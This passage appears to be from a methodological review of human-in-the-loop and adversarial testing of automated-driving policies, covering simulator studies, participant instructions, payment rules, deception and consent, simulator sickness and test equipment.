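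The same participants also started to adapt their driving without being asked. Five of the 13 said they took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to merge in front. Seven became more careful, leaving more room or waiting for the other car to act. The same planner produced these opposite responses in a small and fairly uniform group, mostly students and researchers at the university who already knew something about automated driving. The paper does not split the trials by response, which might have shown whether one strategy led to more trouble than the other.

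The equipment also had limitations. The simulated cars had no rear-view mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads to see the other car, and the weight of the headsets tired them. Both could affect how much they looked around. However, the trials were in random order, so fatigue alone is less likely to explain the difference between automated and human-driven cars. The connection between the simulators may also have added small delays.

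### Cautious cars, pushy cars and cars that respond

The Delft planner had only one driving style. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared three in a virtual-reality study at Cornell University. The researchers recruited 56 licensed drivers who lived in New York City. Six dropped out with motion sickness, and the other 50 each drove 12 trials, one for every combination of four intersection layouts and three automated cars. The researchers asked participants to drive as they would in the real world and, after a practice run, told them that the other cars would be automated.

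The intersections had no traffic lights, and both roads had yield signs. The automated car began by matching the participant's speed so that the two arrived at about the same time. This helps a tester because it creates a conflict over who goes first in nearly every trial, while ordinary traffic would create one only occasionally. After that, its behavior depended on the version. The "never-yield" car drove on. The "always-yield" car slowed down, crept forward at a constant speed to the edge of the intersection, and then drove through. The responsive car used a neural network, trained on encounters between human drivers, to decide whether to cross. If the decision was not to cross, the car kept slowing down and ran the network again.

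The tested controller was partly learned. The network decided only whether to yield, while hand-written rules, including the Intelligent Driver Model, controlled the car's speed. A fault in such a system could come from either part.

Participants found the responsive car the most relaxing and least stressful, and the never-yield car the most stressful. The differences were moderate, between 0.5 and 0.9 points on the rating scale, but they held across all four layouts. People hesitated more with the always-yield car than with the responsive or never-yield cars, which did not differ from each other. Several participants said they could not tell whether the creeping car would wait for them. One who found the never-yield car easy to deal with said its firmness left no doubt about who should go.

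The label "always-yield" is misleading, because the car never clearly stopped to let anyone through. A car that stopped well before the junction might have caused much less hesitation, so the result is better evidence against ambiguous slowness than against yielding. The result also doesn't quite isolate the effect of responding to people, because Yang and colleagues also wanted the responsive car to feel more familiar than the other two. It scored higher for familiarity on a ten-point scale (8.3, compared with 7.4 and 7.3). But when participants complained strongly about the never-yield car, the researchers asked whether such driving felt familiar, and all but two said yes, because they encountered it regularly in New York. One participant gave that car the highest possible score for familiarity and the worst ratings for everything else.

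In interviews, 46 of the 50 participants said that the order of arrival helped them decide whether to yield. Only four mentioned the formal rule that a driver yields to the car on the right when both arrive together. An automated car that relied on the written rule would surprise most of these people, and a test with scripted cars that followed the same rule would never reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues also recorded how the participants drove but left that analysis for a separate publication, so these results cover what people felt and don't show whether the automated cars failed.

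*Game-theoretic Strategies in Mixed Traffic* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a driving-simulator study from the University of Pittsburgh and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. It found that people were more likely to exploit conservative automated cars. When the two cars travelled in parallel, people responded passively to an aggressive car, but their manoeuvres were riskier, with a shorter time to collision (the time until the two cars would hit each other if neither changed course or speed). In head-on encounters, drivers more often insisted on their right of way. Participants who were themselves aggressive drivers cooperated less.

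The abstract describes the automated cars only by driving style, so it is unclear whether their controllers were learned or planned. It also doesn't give the number of participants or trials, or mention any instruction to be adversarial. The size of the effect is therefore hard to judge, but its direction is easy to explain. An earlier online survey, *Understanding Human-machine Cooperation in Game-theoretical Driving Scenarios amid Mixed Traffic* (Zhang, Awad and colleagues, 2024), used scenarios modelled on standard games, including chicken, in which two drivers want the same space and the worst outcome is that neither gives way.

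Suppose a driver gains an amount T by going while the other car yields, R if both yield, S if she yields and the other goes, and P if neither yields, where T > R > S > P. If she thinks that the other car will yield with probability q, going pays better than yielding when

q > (S − P) / ((S − P) + (T − R))

Here T − R is what she gains by not waiting, and S − P is how much worse a crash is than yielding. If a crash matters 99 times as much to her as the gain, she should go only when she is more than 99% sure that the other car will yield. She can rarely be that sure with a human driver, but she might be with a car that has yielded every time so far. In a simulator, where nobody gets hurt, a crash may matter only four times as much as the gain, so being 80% sure is enough. Exploitation is therefore probably more common in simulators than on roads, although the reason for it is the same in both.

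Other experiments support this. Ma and Zhang, in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, cite work by Trende and colleagues in which drivers under time pressure accepted smaller gaps in front of automated cars they knew to be defensive. *Driving In Mixed Traffic*, another simulated-traffic study from Pennsylvania State University, suggests that aggressive and moderate drivers may take advantage of mixed traffic by driving more aggressively. One of Yang and colleagues' participants reported that, on the road in San Francisco, they and a Waymo robotaxi would sometimes stop and face each other for up to 30 seconds, and that the participant usually went first.

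A planner can try to avoid both extremes by estimating what the other driver intends. *Enhancing Social Decision-Making of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2023) tested such a planner on left turns across the path of an oncoming car. The planner continually scores the oncoming driver from 0 (determined to go first) to 1 (about to yield), using both cars' speeds and distances from the point where their paths cross. It then loads settings for that type of driver and solves a small game, in which each side weighs safety against delay, to decide whether to go. The researchers had fitted the settings to recorded human decisions, but the car plans each turn from an explicit model, so they did not test a fully learned policy.

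Fourteen people each drove straight through a simulated intersection without traffic lights in 20 scenarios. Half of the 280 encounters were with the new planner and half with a simpler game-theoretic planner that did not adapt to the driver. The paper does not mention any instruction to drive adversarially. The automated car crossed the intersection in 8.6 seconds on average with the new planner, compared with 11.4 with the simpler one. The participants' average time hardly differed (6.9 seconds with the new planner and 6.5 with the simpler one), but their median was 5.8 seconds with the new planner, compared with 4.8. The automated car may therefore have saved some of its time by delaying the participants.

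There was one collision with the new planner and two with the old one, far too few to show which is safer. Severe conflicts, which Liu and colleagues define as those with a post-encroachment time (the time between one car leaving the crossing point and the other reaching it) of less than two seconds, fell from 13 to five. That drop is more encouraging, but the same 14 people produced all of the conflicts, and the paper gives no significance test for it. Although severe conflicts became rarer, the average post-encroachment time fell from 4.0 to 3.3 seconds, which normally means closer passes. Liu and colleagues argue that many of the long times under the old planner came from misunderstandings and wasted waiting, which is plausible given the other results.

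The old planner's main fault seems to have been that it was cautious at the wrong times. In scenarios that favoured the left-turning car, its decision fitted the participant's only about half the time, compared with at least 96% for the new planner. Across all scenarios, participants felt that the new planner's decisions were compatible with their own in 92% of cases, compared with 67% for the old one. As at Cornell, a hesitant car did not make things easier for the person it was waiting for.

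### Whether drivers and viewers judge alike

People who watch a recording might recognise odd driving as well as drivers do, although they can't exploit a cautious car. Woo and Ahn (2024), in *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models*, asked viewers and drivers the same question. They linked two driving simulators at Pusan National University in South Korea so that one car could cut in ahead of another. A person or one of three controllers drove the car that cut in. None of the controllers was a learned policy in the sense used here. One followed a strategy calculated in advance from a statistical model of real motorway drivers, one solved a game to decide how to drive, and one followed simple rules, keeping a constant speed and cutting in only if it had enough time.

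Ninety-two people watched 16 recorded cut-ins, four for each type of driver, and said whether a human was driving the car that cut in. A second group drove the other car, answered the same question, and then gave their reasons. Nobody told them to make the controllers fail. The table shows how often each group answered "human".

| Who was cutting in | Viewers | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 69% | 75% |
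| Strategy calculated in advance | 74% | 62.5% |
| Game-based controller | 63% | 62.5% |
| Rule-based controller | 35% | 12.5% |

Both groups judged the rule-based controller the least human. It was the only one that the viewers rated significantly differently from the human driver. The viewers rated the strategy calculated in advance slightly above the human, whereas the drivers put the human first. The drivers' answers were also more spread out, which fits Woo and Ahn's impression that people notice differences more strongly when they are driving.

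The sample of drivers is too small to confirm this. Woo and Ahn were still collecting data and wanted more than 30 people. All four of the drivers' percentages are multiples of 12.5, as they would be with eight answers per controller. If so, only one of the eight answers about the rule-based car was "human". If drivers were as likely as viewers to give that answer (35%), there would still be a 17% chance of getting it at most once, so the difference between the groups could easily be luck.

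The reasons drivers gave don't settle the question either. They said a cut-in seemed human when the car's sideways speed rose and then fell, and less human when the steering changed abruptly at the start or the car slowed down while crossing the lane marking. A careful viewer could see most of this in a video. No driver is reported to have tested the other car, for example by closing the gap to see whether it would abandon the cut-in. Only a driver can run such a test, and it should expose a controller that keeps a constant speed.

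The two groups also saw different things. The videos included a view from above, which a driver doesn't have, and showed cut-ins on someone else. The study therefore isn't a fair comparison by the standard set out earlier, which requires drivers and viewers to see the same encounters from the same seat. Judging whether a car seems human is also easier than predicting when it will fail. The evidence so far suggests that viewers can weed out an obviously mechanical controller. Woo and Ahn plan to use viewers for this and keep the slower driving tests for the controllers that remain.

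### The studies side by side

| Study | People and encounters | Person controlled | Tested controller | Adversarial instruction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human-in-the-loop evaluation of autonomous driving agents in CARLA* | Not in abstract | Car ahead or cutting in | Four learned networks | Not in abstract | Most agents collided in cut-ins |
| Scarì and colleagues | 20 people, 40 trials each, half with the automated car | Merging or motorway car | Planner | No | 11 collisions with the automated car, 3 between people; lower perceived safety |
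| Yang and colleagues | 50 people, 12 trials each | Car at an intersection | Learned yielding decision inside rules; two fixed strategies | No | Responsive car least stressful |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not in abstract | Car in parallel and head-on encounters | Conservative or aggressive style; method not in abstract | Not in abstract | People exploited conservative cars more |
| Liu and colleagues | 14 people, 20 encounters each | Oncoming car at a left turn | Planner with settings fitted to human data; simpler planner | None reported | Severe conflicts: 5 with the new planner, 13 with the old |
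| Woo and Ahn | 92 viewers, 16 clips each; a few drivers | Car being cut in on | Two planned controllers, one rule-based | No | Both groups found the rule-based car least human |

The clearest shared finding is that people change how they drive in response to the automated car. Some of the Delft participants sped up to get ahead of it, and others hung back. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the car's driving style affected how likely people were to exploit it.

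The studies also suggest that an automated car's behavior can be too hard to interpret, even when it drives slowly. People made very similar complaints about the Delft planner's changes of speed and Cornell's creeping car, and the older planner in the left-turn study left people similarly unsure. A collision count can easily miss this confusion. In the Delft and left-turn experiments, where people drove normally against planners, over 97% of encounters with the automated car ended without a collision. The Aalto agents did much worse in cut-ins, but the experiments differed in road layout, type of controller and perhaps what the driver was trying to do, so these results don't justify ranking learned policies below planners.

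The six studies cover a narrow range of situations. Apart from the 92 people who only watched videos, every participant controlled a car in a simulator, and nearly all the encounters were about who would go first. None of the studies had a participant act as a pedestrian or cyclist facing the automated car. Most also had too few participants to show how much results differ from person to person.

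The largest gap is that none of the six accounts describes a test combining a learned policy, a participant instructed to make it fail, and a fixed-scenario control from the same starting positions. A convincing test of the case for human opponents would need all three. Only the Aalto thesis clearly tested fully learned policies, and its abstract mentions neither an adversarial instruction nor such a control. The two fixed strategies in the Cornell study were a different kind of control, because they replaced the tested car's behaviour, not the participant's. Outside these six, the swerving driver in the lane swap by Leung and colleagues was an adversary, but the car under test ran a planner.

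The missing experiment would need little new software, since PCLA can already run different trained agents in CARLA. Researchers could give participants an hour to make a learned policy fail, run prewritten scripts for the same number of encounters, and count the distinct failures each method produced.

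## Choosing participants, instructions and incentives

A participant who spends an hour trying to make a learned policy fail can find real faults, or can just cause crashes that no driver could have avoided. The outcome depends largely on what the tester decides beforehand: whom to recruit, what to tell them, what to ask them to do, what to pay them for and how long to keep them.

### What to ask the participant to do

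Each of the three roles answers a different question, so the tester should settle the question first.

| Role | Sample instruction | Question it answers | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road user | "Drive as you would on your way to work. Nobody is keeping score." | Does the policy cope with normal driving? | Participants keep feinting or blocking to see what happens |
| Self-interested road user | "You are late. You get 10 points for merging first and lose 40 for a collision." | Do people learn to take advantage of the policy? | Participants crash as often as adversaries do, or wait as often as ordinary drivers do |
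| Adversary | "Make the other car drive badly. A crash counts only if a careful driver in its place could have avoided it." | Can a determined person find a fault? | Most crashes come from ramming |

The instruction "Drive as you normally would" lets each participant decide how much getting ahead matters. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) instead asked everyone to keep their initial speed but prevent a collision. Nine pairs of people met at a merge, controlling only their speed, and would collide if neither changed it. The steering wheel vibrated more strongly the further they strayed from their initial speed. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023), which uses the same data, quotes a further reminder that this was "a scientific experiment, not a game or a race". A collision paused the simulation for 20 seconds,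 longer than the roughly 16 seconds a trial took. There were 28 collisions in 990 trials. Every trial carried this penalty, so it is unclear how many more collisions there would have been without it.

In *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality*, Schmidt, Terwilliger and colleagues (2019) had a similar worry about pedestrians. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 22 people wearing headsets walked into a virtual road in front of cars that followed 15 programmed patterns. Some of the cars reacted to the pedestrian, but none ran a trained policy. The researchers asked participants to act as if they were in a hurry, but to take only risks they would take with real cars. They also showed everyone what a collision was like (a sound, then an immediate return to the starting area) so that nobody would cause one out of curiosity. In two of the patterns,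 the car arrived within two or four seconds so that people would not assume they could always cross.

Excluding those two patterns and a third designed to prevent crossing, participants crossed in front of the car on 82% of 263 occasions and collided with it on four. Most still crossed when the car behaved strangely and they trusted it less. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that, because they had told people to hurry, it is hard to know whether distrust would otherwise have kept more of them on the kerb. When an instruction pushes participants too hard, the data show nearly all of them doing the same thing, whatever the car does. After each attempt, the researchers also asked participants whether they would have acted the same way in the real world, an easy check that any test could include.

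A polite policy can make participants careless too. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) covers 31 studies from 2010 to 2020. In 22 of them, the car might or might not yield, so participants had to pay attention. In five, it slowed down every time, and participants can learn from this to step straight into the road. A tester can't make a frozen policy less polite, but she can mix in scripted cars that don't yield and leave them out of the scoring. This is unsuitable for testing whether people will exploit the politeness, because the scripted cars would discourage them from trying.

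Other designs deliberately create difficult situations, such as the staged cut-ins in *Human-in-the-loop evaluation of autonomous driving agents in CARLA*. *Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol* (Tang, Zillmann and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Technical University of Munich, falls between the two approaches. It put 30 people on a simulated motorway with a pink car. Either a hidden human driver or the i4Driving model, a program meant to imitate human driving, controlled the pink car. The researchers asked participants to drive as in real traffic and obey the rules, but also encouraged them to try different ways of interacting with the pink car. Each participant met it three times in a row in each situation and commented aloud while driving.

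Some participants sped up to stop the pink car from merging. The i4Driving model could not handle this, and the car drove on along the hard shoulder or vanished at the end of the slip road. Half of the 30 participants remarked on it. The vanishing was a technical problem, but the failed merge was a real weakness of the model, which looks for a gap by following the car ahead in the next lane and ignores the cars behind. A mild invitation to experiment was enough to expose this weakness, without anyone being told to cause a crash. Because of that invitation, the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary drivers would block a merging car.

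One group of participants can take all three roles if they drive normally first, then for points, and only then as adversaries. Someone who has spent half an hour looking for faults in the policy will find it hard to go back to driving as they would on the way to work.

### Paying for the right collisions

Under the sample rule for self-interested drivers, a collision loses four times as many points as merging first earns, the same ratio as in the earlier simulator example. The penalty would have to be 990 points to make participants wait until they are 99% sure, rather than 80% sure, that the other car will yield. One collision would then wipe out a whole session's earnings, and most people would probably stop competing. Although points can make a simulator more competitive, they can't easily make it feel as dangerous as a road.

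Two studies of people inside automated cars show other ways to pay participants. In *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024), drivers received a cash bonus if they reached an imaginary work meeting in under three minutes while obeying traffic law. An all-or-nothing bonus creates time pressure, but only until a driver realises that she will be late. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) deducted 15 points for changing lanes too late before a stopped vehicle and 25 for either a collision or last-minute automatic braking, so drivers gained nothing by relying on the car to prevent a collision. However, only the highest scorers received cash, which tempts drivers who have fallen behind to gamble. A burst of risky driving by low scorers towards the end of the session would be a sign of this.

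Paying an adversary a bonus for every collision mostly rewards ramming. The table compares this rule with one that pays only for avoidable collisions, those that a stated reference driver in the tested car's place would have prevented. All the rates are invented. The first rule pays €5 for any collision, while the second pays €5 for an avoidable one and deducts €1 for any other.

| Way of driving | Avoidable collisions | Other collisions | Average pay, first rule | Average pay, second rule |
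|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramming | 5% | 85% | €4.50 | −€0.60 |
| Practised feint | 15% | 5% | €1.00 | €0.70 |
| First attempts at a feint | 5% | 10% | €0.75 | €0.15 |
| Normal driving | 0% | 0% | €0.00 | €0.00 |

Under the first rule, a participant who wants money should ram the tested car every time, whereas under the second, ramming is the worst option and a practised feint is the best. If the deduction were €3 instead of €1, first attempts at a feint would lose 5 cents on average, and participants would do better to stop experimenting. Each participant could start with a balance of, say, €10, so that a few failed attempts don't leave anyone owing money.

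The second rule still pays people to repeat the same trick all session. A tester could instead pay €5 for the first collision of a given kind, €1 for each of the next three, and nothing after that. The few paid repeats would show whether the failure can be reproduced. Paying only for collisions would also discourage people from looking for needless emergency stops or stand-offs, so the tester should pay for those too.

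The same problem comes up when an algorithm designs the encounters. In *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024), a "teacher" policy proposes scenarios. It is rewarded when a "student" policy collides in them and penalized when a collision occurs with the teacher driving every car. A further term keeps the driving close to recorded traffic. Like the €1 deduction, the penalty removes hopeless scenarios, but it is a looser standard because the teacher can also change how the troublesome cars drive, whereas a reference driver has to respond to what the participant actually did.

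A bad payoff rule is easy to recognise afterwards. If it encouraged ramming, the runs will show high closing speeds and steering aimed at the tested car, and the reference driver will also crash in replays. If it didn't limit rewards for repeating the same trick, a long list of failures may contain that trick many times.

### Who should drive

No study described so far compares ordinary drivers, professional drivers, gamers and engineers as participants testing the same learned policy, so the choice of participants rests mostly on reasoning.

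Ordinary drivers are the natural choice for the first question in the table of roles, but the people who volunteer are often young or work nearby. Schmidt and colleagues recruited staff from the MIT transport centre that surrounded their lab and compensated them with bananas and donuts. Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024) ran a Dutch overtaking experiment, described in *In the driver's mind*, with 30 participants aged 18 to 35. They caution that people of this age tend to take more risks in simulators, possibly because of experience with video games. If a study with only young drivers reports many near misses, the drivers' risk-taking may explain more of them than the policy does.

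Professional drivers can hold a chosen speed or gap and repeat an action on request, which makes them useful for confirming known failures and for tests on a track. Gamers should be quick with the controls and used to looking for weaknesses in programmed opponents, but they may also find moves that depend on the simulator's physics, such as swerving at a speed that would make a real car slide.

Engineers who know the policy can save a lot of time. In the earlier merge example, someone who didn't know the policy needed five tries to discover that easing off and then accelerating would trap the tested car. Someone who knew that the car pulls out whenever it predicts a gap of at least 15 m could work out the move in advance and succeed on her first try. Starting 10 m behind, she slows by 1.5 m/s in the first second. The gap is then 10.75 m and the car predicts 15.25 m, so it pulls out. She speeds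 up by 7 m/s during the lane change and ends up 4.75 m behind the car, under the 5 m limit.

Her success shows that the fault exists, but not that anyone else would stumble on it, and she did not look for faults she had not already thought of. If failures come in the first few encounters and all involve the same known threshold, the engineers have confirmed their suspicions more than they have searched for new faults. Participants with too little skill run off the road by themselves or mistime their cut-ins, and the policy looks safe because nobody managed to test it.

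A study can use both groups by letting gamers or engineers hunt for failures first, then giving ordinary drivers the same starting positions with no hint of what to do. The second stage shows whether a fault also appears when nobody is trying to cause it.

It helps to measure participants' driving skill, whoever they are. *The Relationship Between Cognition and Sensorimotor Behavior in an F1 Driving Simulation* had participants practise until they had twice completed a lap in under 80 seconds or 30 minutes had passed, and recorded how long they needed. A tester could do the same with a simple task, such as pulling in 10 m ahead of a scripted car, and then check whether the people who learned fastest also found most of the failures.

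### What to tell participants about the other car

In an adversarial test, there is usually no reason to hide that the other car is automated, but many researchers prefer not to tell ordinary drivers. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* did not mention it to participants, whereas Scarì and colleagues falsely told each pair that they would meet only each other. The Delft team gave three reasons: drivers on a real road may not know whether another car is automated, their opinions about automated cars could affect how they drive, and people who know that there is a difference will look for it.

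The third reason is a good one, because people can find a difference where there isn't any. In a study by Mohammad and colleagues, participants repeatedly decided whether to overtake a slow car while another came towards them. In one session, they knew the oncoming car was automated. In the other, they believed it was driven by the experimenter, who sat beside them at an unconnected simulator. The same program controlled the car in both sessions. Participants overtook about equally often in each, yet afterwards they were moderately certain that the two cars had behaved differently.

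This casts some doubt on the differences that drivers in the Delft merging experiment reported between cars of different colours, because the questionnaire asked them directly whether they had noticed any. Some might have said yes even if they hadn't. The green and grey cars ran the same planner and each participant met both, so if people also reported differences between those two, part of the effect was imagined.

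Telling participants how an automated car will behave is riskier than telling them that it is automated. Mohammad and colleagues note that in two earlier studies, drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of automated cars after researchers told them how the cars behaved. Studies that gave no such information found no difference. The smaller gaps may be a demand effect, in which people do what they think the researcher expects, or just a sensible response to the information. In both cases, a tester who tells participants that the car always yields can't later claim that they discovered this themselves.

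Tang and colleagues used the opposite deception. They told participants that programs controlled every car, but in half of the drives a person secretly working with the researchers drove the pink car from another room. Any opinion participants held about automated cars therefore applied equally to the human and the program, which made the comparison fairer. Participants rated the human as more realistic and more predictable.

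The researchers also counted each realism rating above the midpoint as a vote for "human" and each one below it as a vote for "program". Their table lists 108 of these votes under drives with the human, but 30 people who each rated the human three times can give at most 90. The table's row and column labels seem to be swapped. If so, participants judged the human to be human in 68 of 79 votes (86%) and the program to be human in 40 of 77 (52%). Most people evidently recognised human driving despite the false label.

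A hidden confederate could be even more useful in an adversarial test. If participants try to make every car fail, and a person secretly drives some of the cars, the tester learns how often a human driver fails under the same attack. The confederate would have to agree to being cut off repeatedly for a day, and would get better at handling it, so several people should share the job.

Any of these deceptions can fail without the tester noticing. Before revealing the deception, she should ask an open question, such as "Did anything about the other car seem different from what we told you?" If the main result disappears when she leaves out the people who had guessed, the deception was not working. A sudden change in someone's driving halfway through the session, with no change in the tested car, also suggests that it has failed.

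### Consent and debriefing

Researchers also need participants' permission to deceive them. In the United States, some behavioural research is exempt from the usual ethics review. According to SACHRP's *Attachment B* (2017), guidance from a committee that advises the US health department, this exemption is meant for studies with a low risk of harm and participants who agree in advance. Under the rule, as reproduced in Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*, a study that misleads people about its nature or purpose qualifies only if they agree beforehand to being misled or kept unaware. Brown University advises researchers to tell participants that some parts of the study will not be explained until it has ended. For a driving test, the consent form might say: "We will leave out some facts about the other vehicles, or describe them inaccurately, until the end." That wording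 puts everyone slightly on guard, which is a reason to leave facts out rather than invent them when either would work.

In *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, Brigham Young University asks researchers to debrief participants as soon as feasible, covering the study's real purpose, the reasons for the deception and whatever was withheld. Tang and colleagues took participants to see the second simulator room, which is more convincing than a leaflet. Oklahoma State University allows a delay when people who have finished might tell those still to come, which is quite likely in a lab that recruits its own students and neighbours. It is a sign of a leak if later participants behave from their first encounter the way earlier ones did only by the end.

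Participants in adversarial tests may learn how to make an automated car crash. *D4+* (2025), which describes an automated search for dangerous manoeuvres, warns that if a cut-in defeats one automated car, malicious drivers anywhere could use it against others. If the tested policy is already on the road, the tester should agree with participants beforehand that they will keep exploits confidential. The tester should also tell the developer first and publish the exact speeds and timings only after a fix.

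### Practice, fatigue and sickness

Estimates of how long people need to get used to a simulator vary widely. *The Impact of Physical Motion Cues on Driver Braking Performance* reports that experienced participants needed one to three minutes and inexperienced ones needed five to ten. *The Relationship Between Drivers' Cognitive Fatigue and Speed Variability* cites about 12 minutes for straight roads and 15 for curved ones, and treats the first 15 minutes of driving as practice. The five minutes that Tang and colleagues allowed may have been too short for some participants.

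A fixed skill target avoids having to guess how much practice participants need. For example, they could practise until they have merged behind a scripted car three times in a row without leaving the lane, with a limit of 15 minutes. They should not practise against the tested policy, because their first encounter with it can't be repeated and may be the most informative. Signs of too little practice are wobbly steering and missed pedals in the first few trials, and failures that disappear once the participant can drive the simulator.

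Session lengths also vary. Schmidt and colleagues limited theirs to 30 minutes, while the Munich sessions took about 90, with breaks as needed. Mohammad and colleagues ran 130 trials per person in two 45-minute sessions, with a 15-minute rest between them and a short task away from the screen after every 13 trials. They found no evidence that people overtook more or less often in the second session. Looking for faults is probably more tiring than deciding whether to overtake, so an adversarial session may need to be shorter. Tired participants react more slowly and less consistently, and stop trying anything new. If a participant stops finding failures after 40 minutes, the tester can't tell whether the policy has no more faults or the participant is tired, unless a rested person then takes over.

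Simulator sickness is harder to plan for. *Factors Associated With Virtual Reality Sickness in Head-Mounted Displays* reports an average dropout rate of 15.6% across 46 headset experiments, although it counts only experiments that reported dropouts. Using screens doesn't solve the problem. In Munich, only 2 of 32 people were excluded because of motion sickness, but Strelau and Deml (2026) lost 13 of 45 in a projection-screen simulator in Karlsruhe (*Confident but incomplete*). Their final sample had 29 men and 2 women, with an average age of 23.

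Older people may be much more prone to simulator sickness. *Medical Marijuana Initiation and Simulated Driving Performance Among Mid-to-Late-Life Adults* reports that sickness ended the first drive for 22 of 44 participants, 8 of 23 in one group and 14 of 21 in the other. The difference between the groups could be chance, but dropout like this can leave a comparison based mostly on people who don't easily get sick. Hard braking and swerving could well make sickness worse for adversaries. A tester should report how many people started and finished in each role, and what kind of people dropped out. If almost everyone who finished is a young man who plays racing games, the policy has hardly been tested against anyone else.

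Testers should decide in advance when to stop a session because of sickness. *Inattentional Blindness During Driving in Younger and Older Adults* had participants report any symptoms after a five-minute practice drive and confirm that they were happy to go on. *Increased visual and cognitive demands emphasize the importance of meeting visual needs* repeated a sickness questionnaire after each block of driving. A tester could ask for a sickness rating from 0 to 10 every ten minutes, pause at 3 and end the session at 5, even if the participant wants to continue. A fixed rule is more important when there are bonuses, because participants who are winning money have a reason to hide that they feel ill. Those who stop early should keep any bonus they have earned and receive the full basic fee.

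A participant who gets simulator sickness may also have to drive home. *Post-exposure effects of simulator sickness in motion-based flight simulators* reviewed 14 studies and found that only five had followed the after-effects over time. With so little evidence on how long symptoms last, it is safer to ask participants beforehand to come by bus or train.

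## Building the simulator or track test

The participant's task largely determines what equipment a tester needs. Someone who only speeds up or slows down at a merge needs two pedals, while someone who steps off a kerb and then changes her mind needs room to walk. The equipment has to transmit these actions to the tested policy in a form it can use, or the policy may fail for reasons unrelated to how well it drives.

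### From a keyboard to a test track

The simplest set-up is a keyboard and a view from above, as in the online demonstration of *PufferDrive 2.0*. Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive* documentation describes two ways to turn key presses into motion. Each tap can move the acceleration along a seven-level scale, or a pressed key can change it at a fixed rate. A participant can time a feint well with keys, but she can't control acceleration as finely as she could with a pedal. The view from above also lets her see around corners and behind her, so she is better informed than a real driver.

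For each vehicle within 50 m, the policy receives the same seven numbers as in training, which give the vehicle's relative position, length, width, direction and speed. They don't include indicators, brake lights or gestures, so a participant can't mislead the policy by signalling one way and going the other.

A steering wheel and pedals allow finer control than a keyboard. In CommonRoad-Game, Bi and Wang's simulator, the brake pedal sets the braking signal directly, whereas the signal from a held key takes 0.4 seconds to reach its maximum. A car at 15 m/s covers about 6 m in that time. A single screen shows little of what is to the side, so it suits tests of following and cut-ins better than tests at junctions.

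Linked virtual reality solves that problem, because participants can turn their heads. *Strangers in a Strange Land* (Goedicke, Zolkov and colleagues, 2022) describes StrangeLand, a two-driver system that costs about $2,500 and, without its laptops, fits in a large suitcase. A sensor on each headset tracks the driver's hands, and each driver can see the other's head and hands from up to 20 m away. Participants waved at each other and often got a wave back. The study had no automated car. If a tested policy replaced one of the drivers, it could receive a wave only through camera images or as a separate input.

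*JaywalkerVR* (Mukoya, Weng and colleagues, 2024) lets people control a pedestrian in CARLA by walking around a tracked area about 10 m across, which is enough for a two-lane street but not a wide one. The simulated pedestrian moves with the headset, and software animates the legs to match the walking speed. This preserves hesitation, retreat and glances at traffic, which are mostly lost with a keyboard. But the whole simulated body turns with the headset, so a pedestrian who only glances at a car appears to turn and face it. This could cause errors in a policy that uses posture to predict intentions. Most of the cars use CARLA's built-in autopilot, which stops when it detects a pedestrian, so a tester would have to replace it with the policy being tested.

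On a track, the tested policy can drive a real car. *VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025), from Tongji University in Shanghai, combines a physical track with a virtual copy of it. A person in a driving simulator can control a virtual car or a physical one. The physical vehicles include a remote-controlled chassis with a soft foam body for risky manoeuvres. The tested car can detect a physical opponent with its own cameras, radar and laser sensors, while the platform sends it a virtual opponent's position as data.

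In *MetAdv*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a similar mixed platform they built at Beihang University. It supports testing that progresses from pure simulation through hardware to real vehicles. The human participant sits in the tested car and can take over, so an interactive test would need a second person to control the other road user.

| Set-up | Human actions it preserves | What it loses or distorts | What the policy can receive |
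|---|---|---|---|
| View from above, keyboard | Timing of steering, braking and acceleration | Fine pedal control, a driver's limited view | Usually exact positions and speeds |
| Screen, wheel and pedals | Fine steering and pedal control | Looking sideways, gestures | Exact positions, or simulated sensor readings in a simulator such as CARLA |
| Linked virtual-reality driving | Also head turns and, with tracking, hand gestures | The physical feel of braking and turning | The same, with gestures only if the tester adds them |
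| Walking in virtual reality | Walking, hesitating, stepping back, looking around | Long crossings, untracked arms and legs | The same, with posture only as good as the tracking |
| Track, physical opponent | Real vehicle motion | Dangerous moves, unless the driver is remote | Real sensor readings |
| Track, virtual opponent | Whatever the driver's simulator preserves | The opponent's physical presence | Real readings of the road, plus the opponent's position as data |

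### Exact positions or cameras

A policy that receives exact positions only has to decide what to do, while one that drives from camera images must also detect the other car and judge its distance and speed. If a participant cuts in and a policy with exact positions hits her, its decision was probably at fault. If a camera-based policy hits her, it may not have detected her car, or the simulator's graphics may differ too much from its training images. Because the same manoeuvre tests different abilities in each, little can be inferred about one kind of policy from the other's collision rate.

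Wang and colleagues connected Autoware, a complete open-source driving system, to CARLA, where it detected their simulated pedestrian through simulated sensors. When a system has separate parts, as Autoware does, a tester can repeat a failed encounter with exact positions in place of the detection results. If the failure disappears, detection was the likely cause. An end-to-end network usually has no place to insert positions, so the tester can only change the picture, for instance the lighting or the colour of the participant's car, and check whether the failure persists.

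A simulator that gives the policy exact positions may still leave out distant vehicles. In PufferDrive, the policy receives nothing about vehicles more than 50 m away. One of the simulator's motion models caps speed at 20 m/s, and two cars approaching head-on at that speed would collide 1.25 seconds after coming into range. Such a crash may be due more to the limited range of the input than to the policy's judgement.

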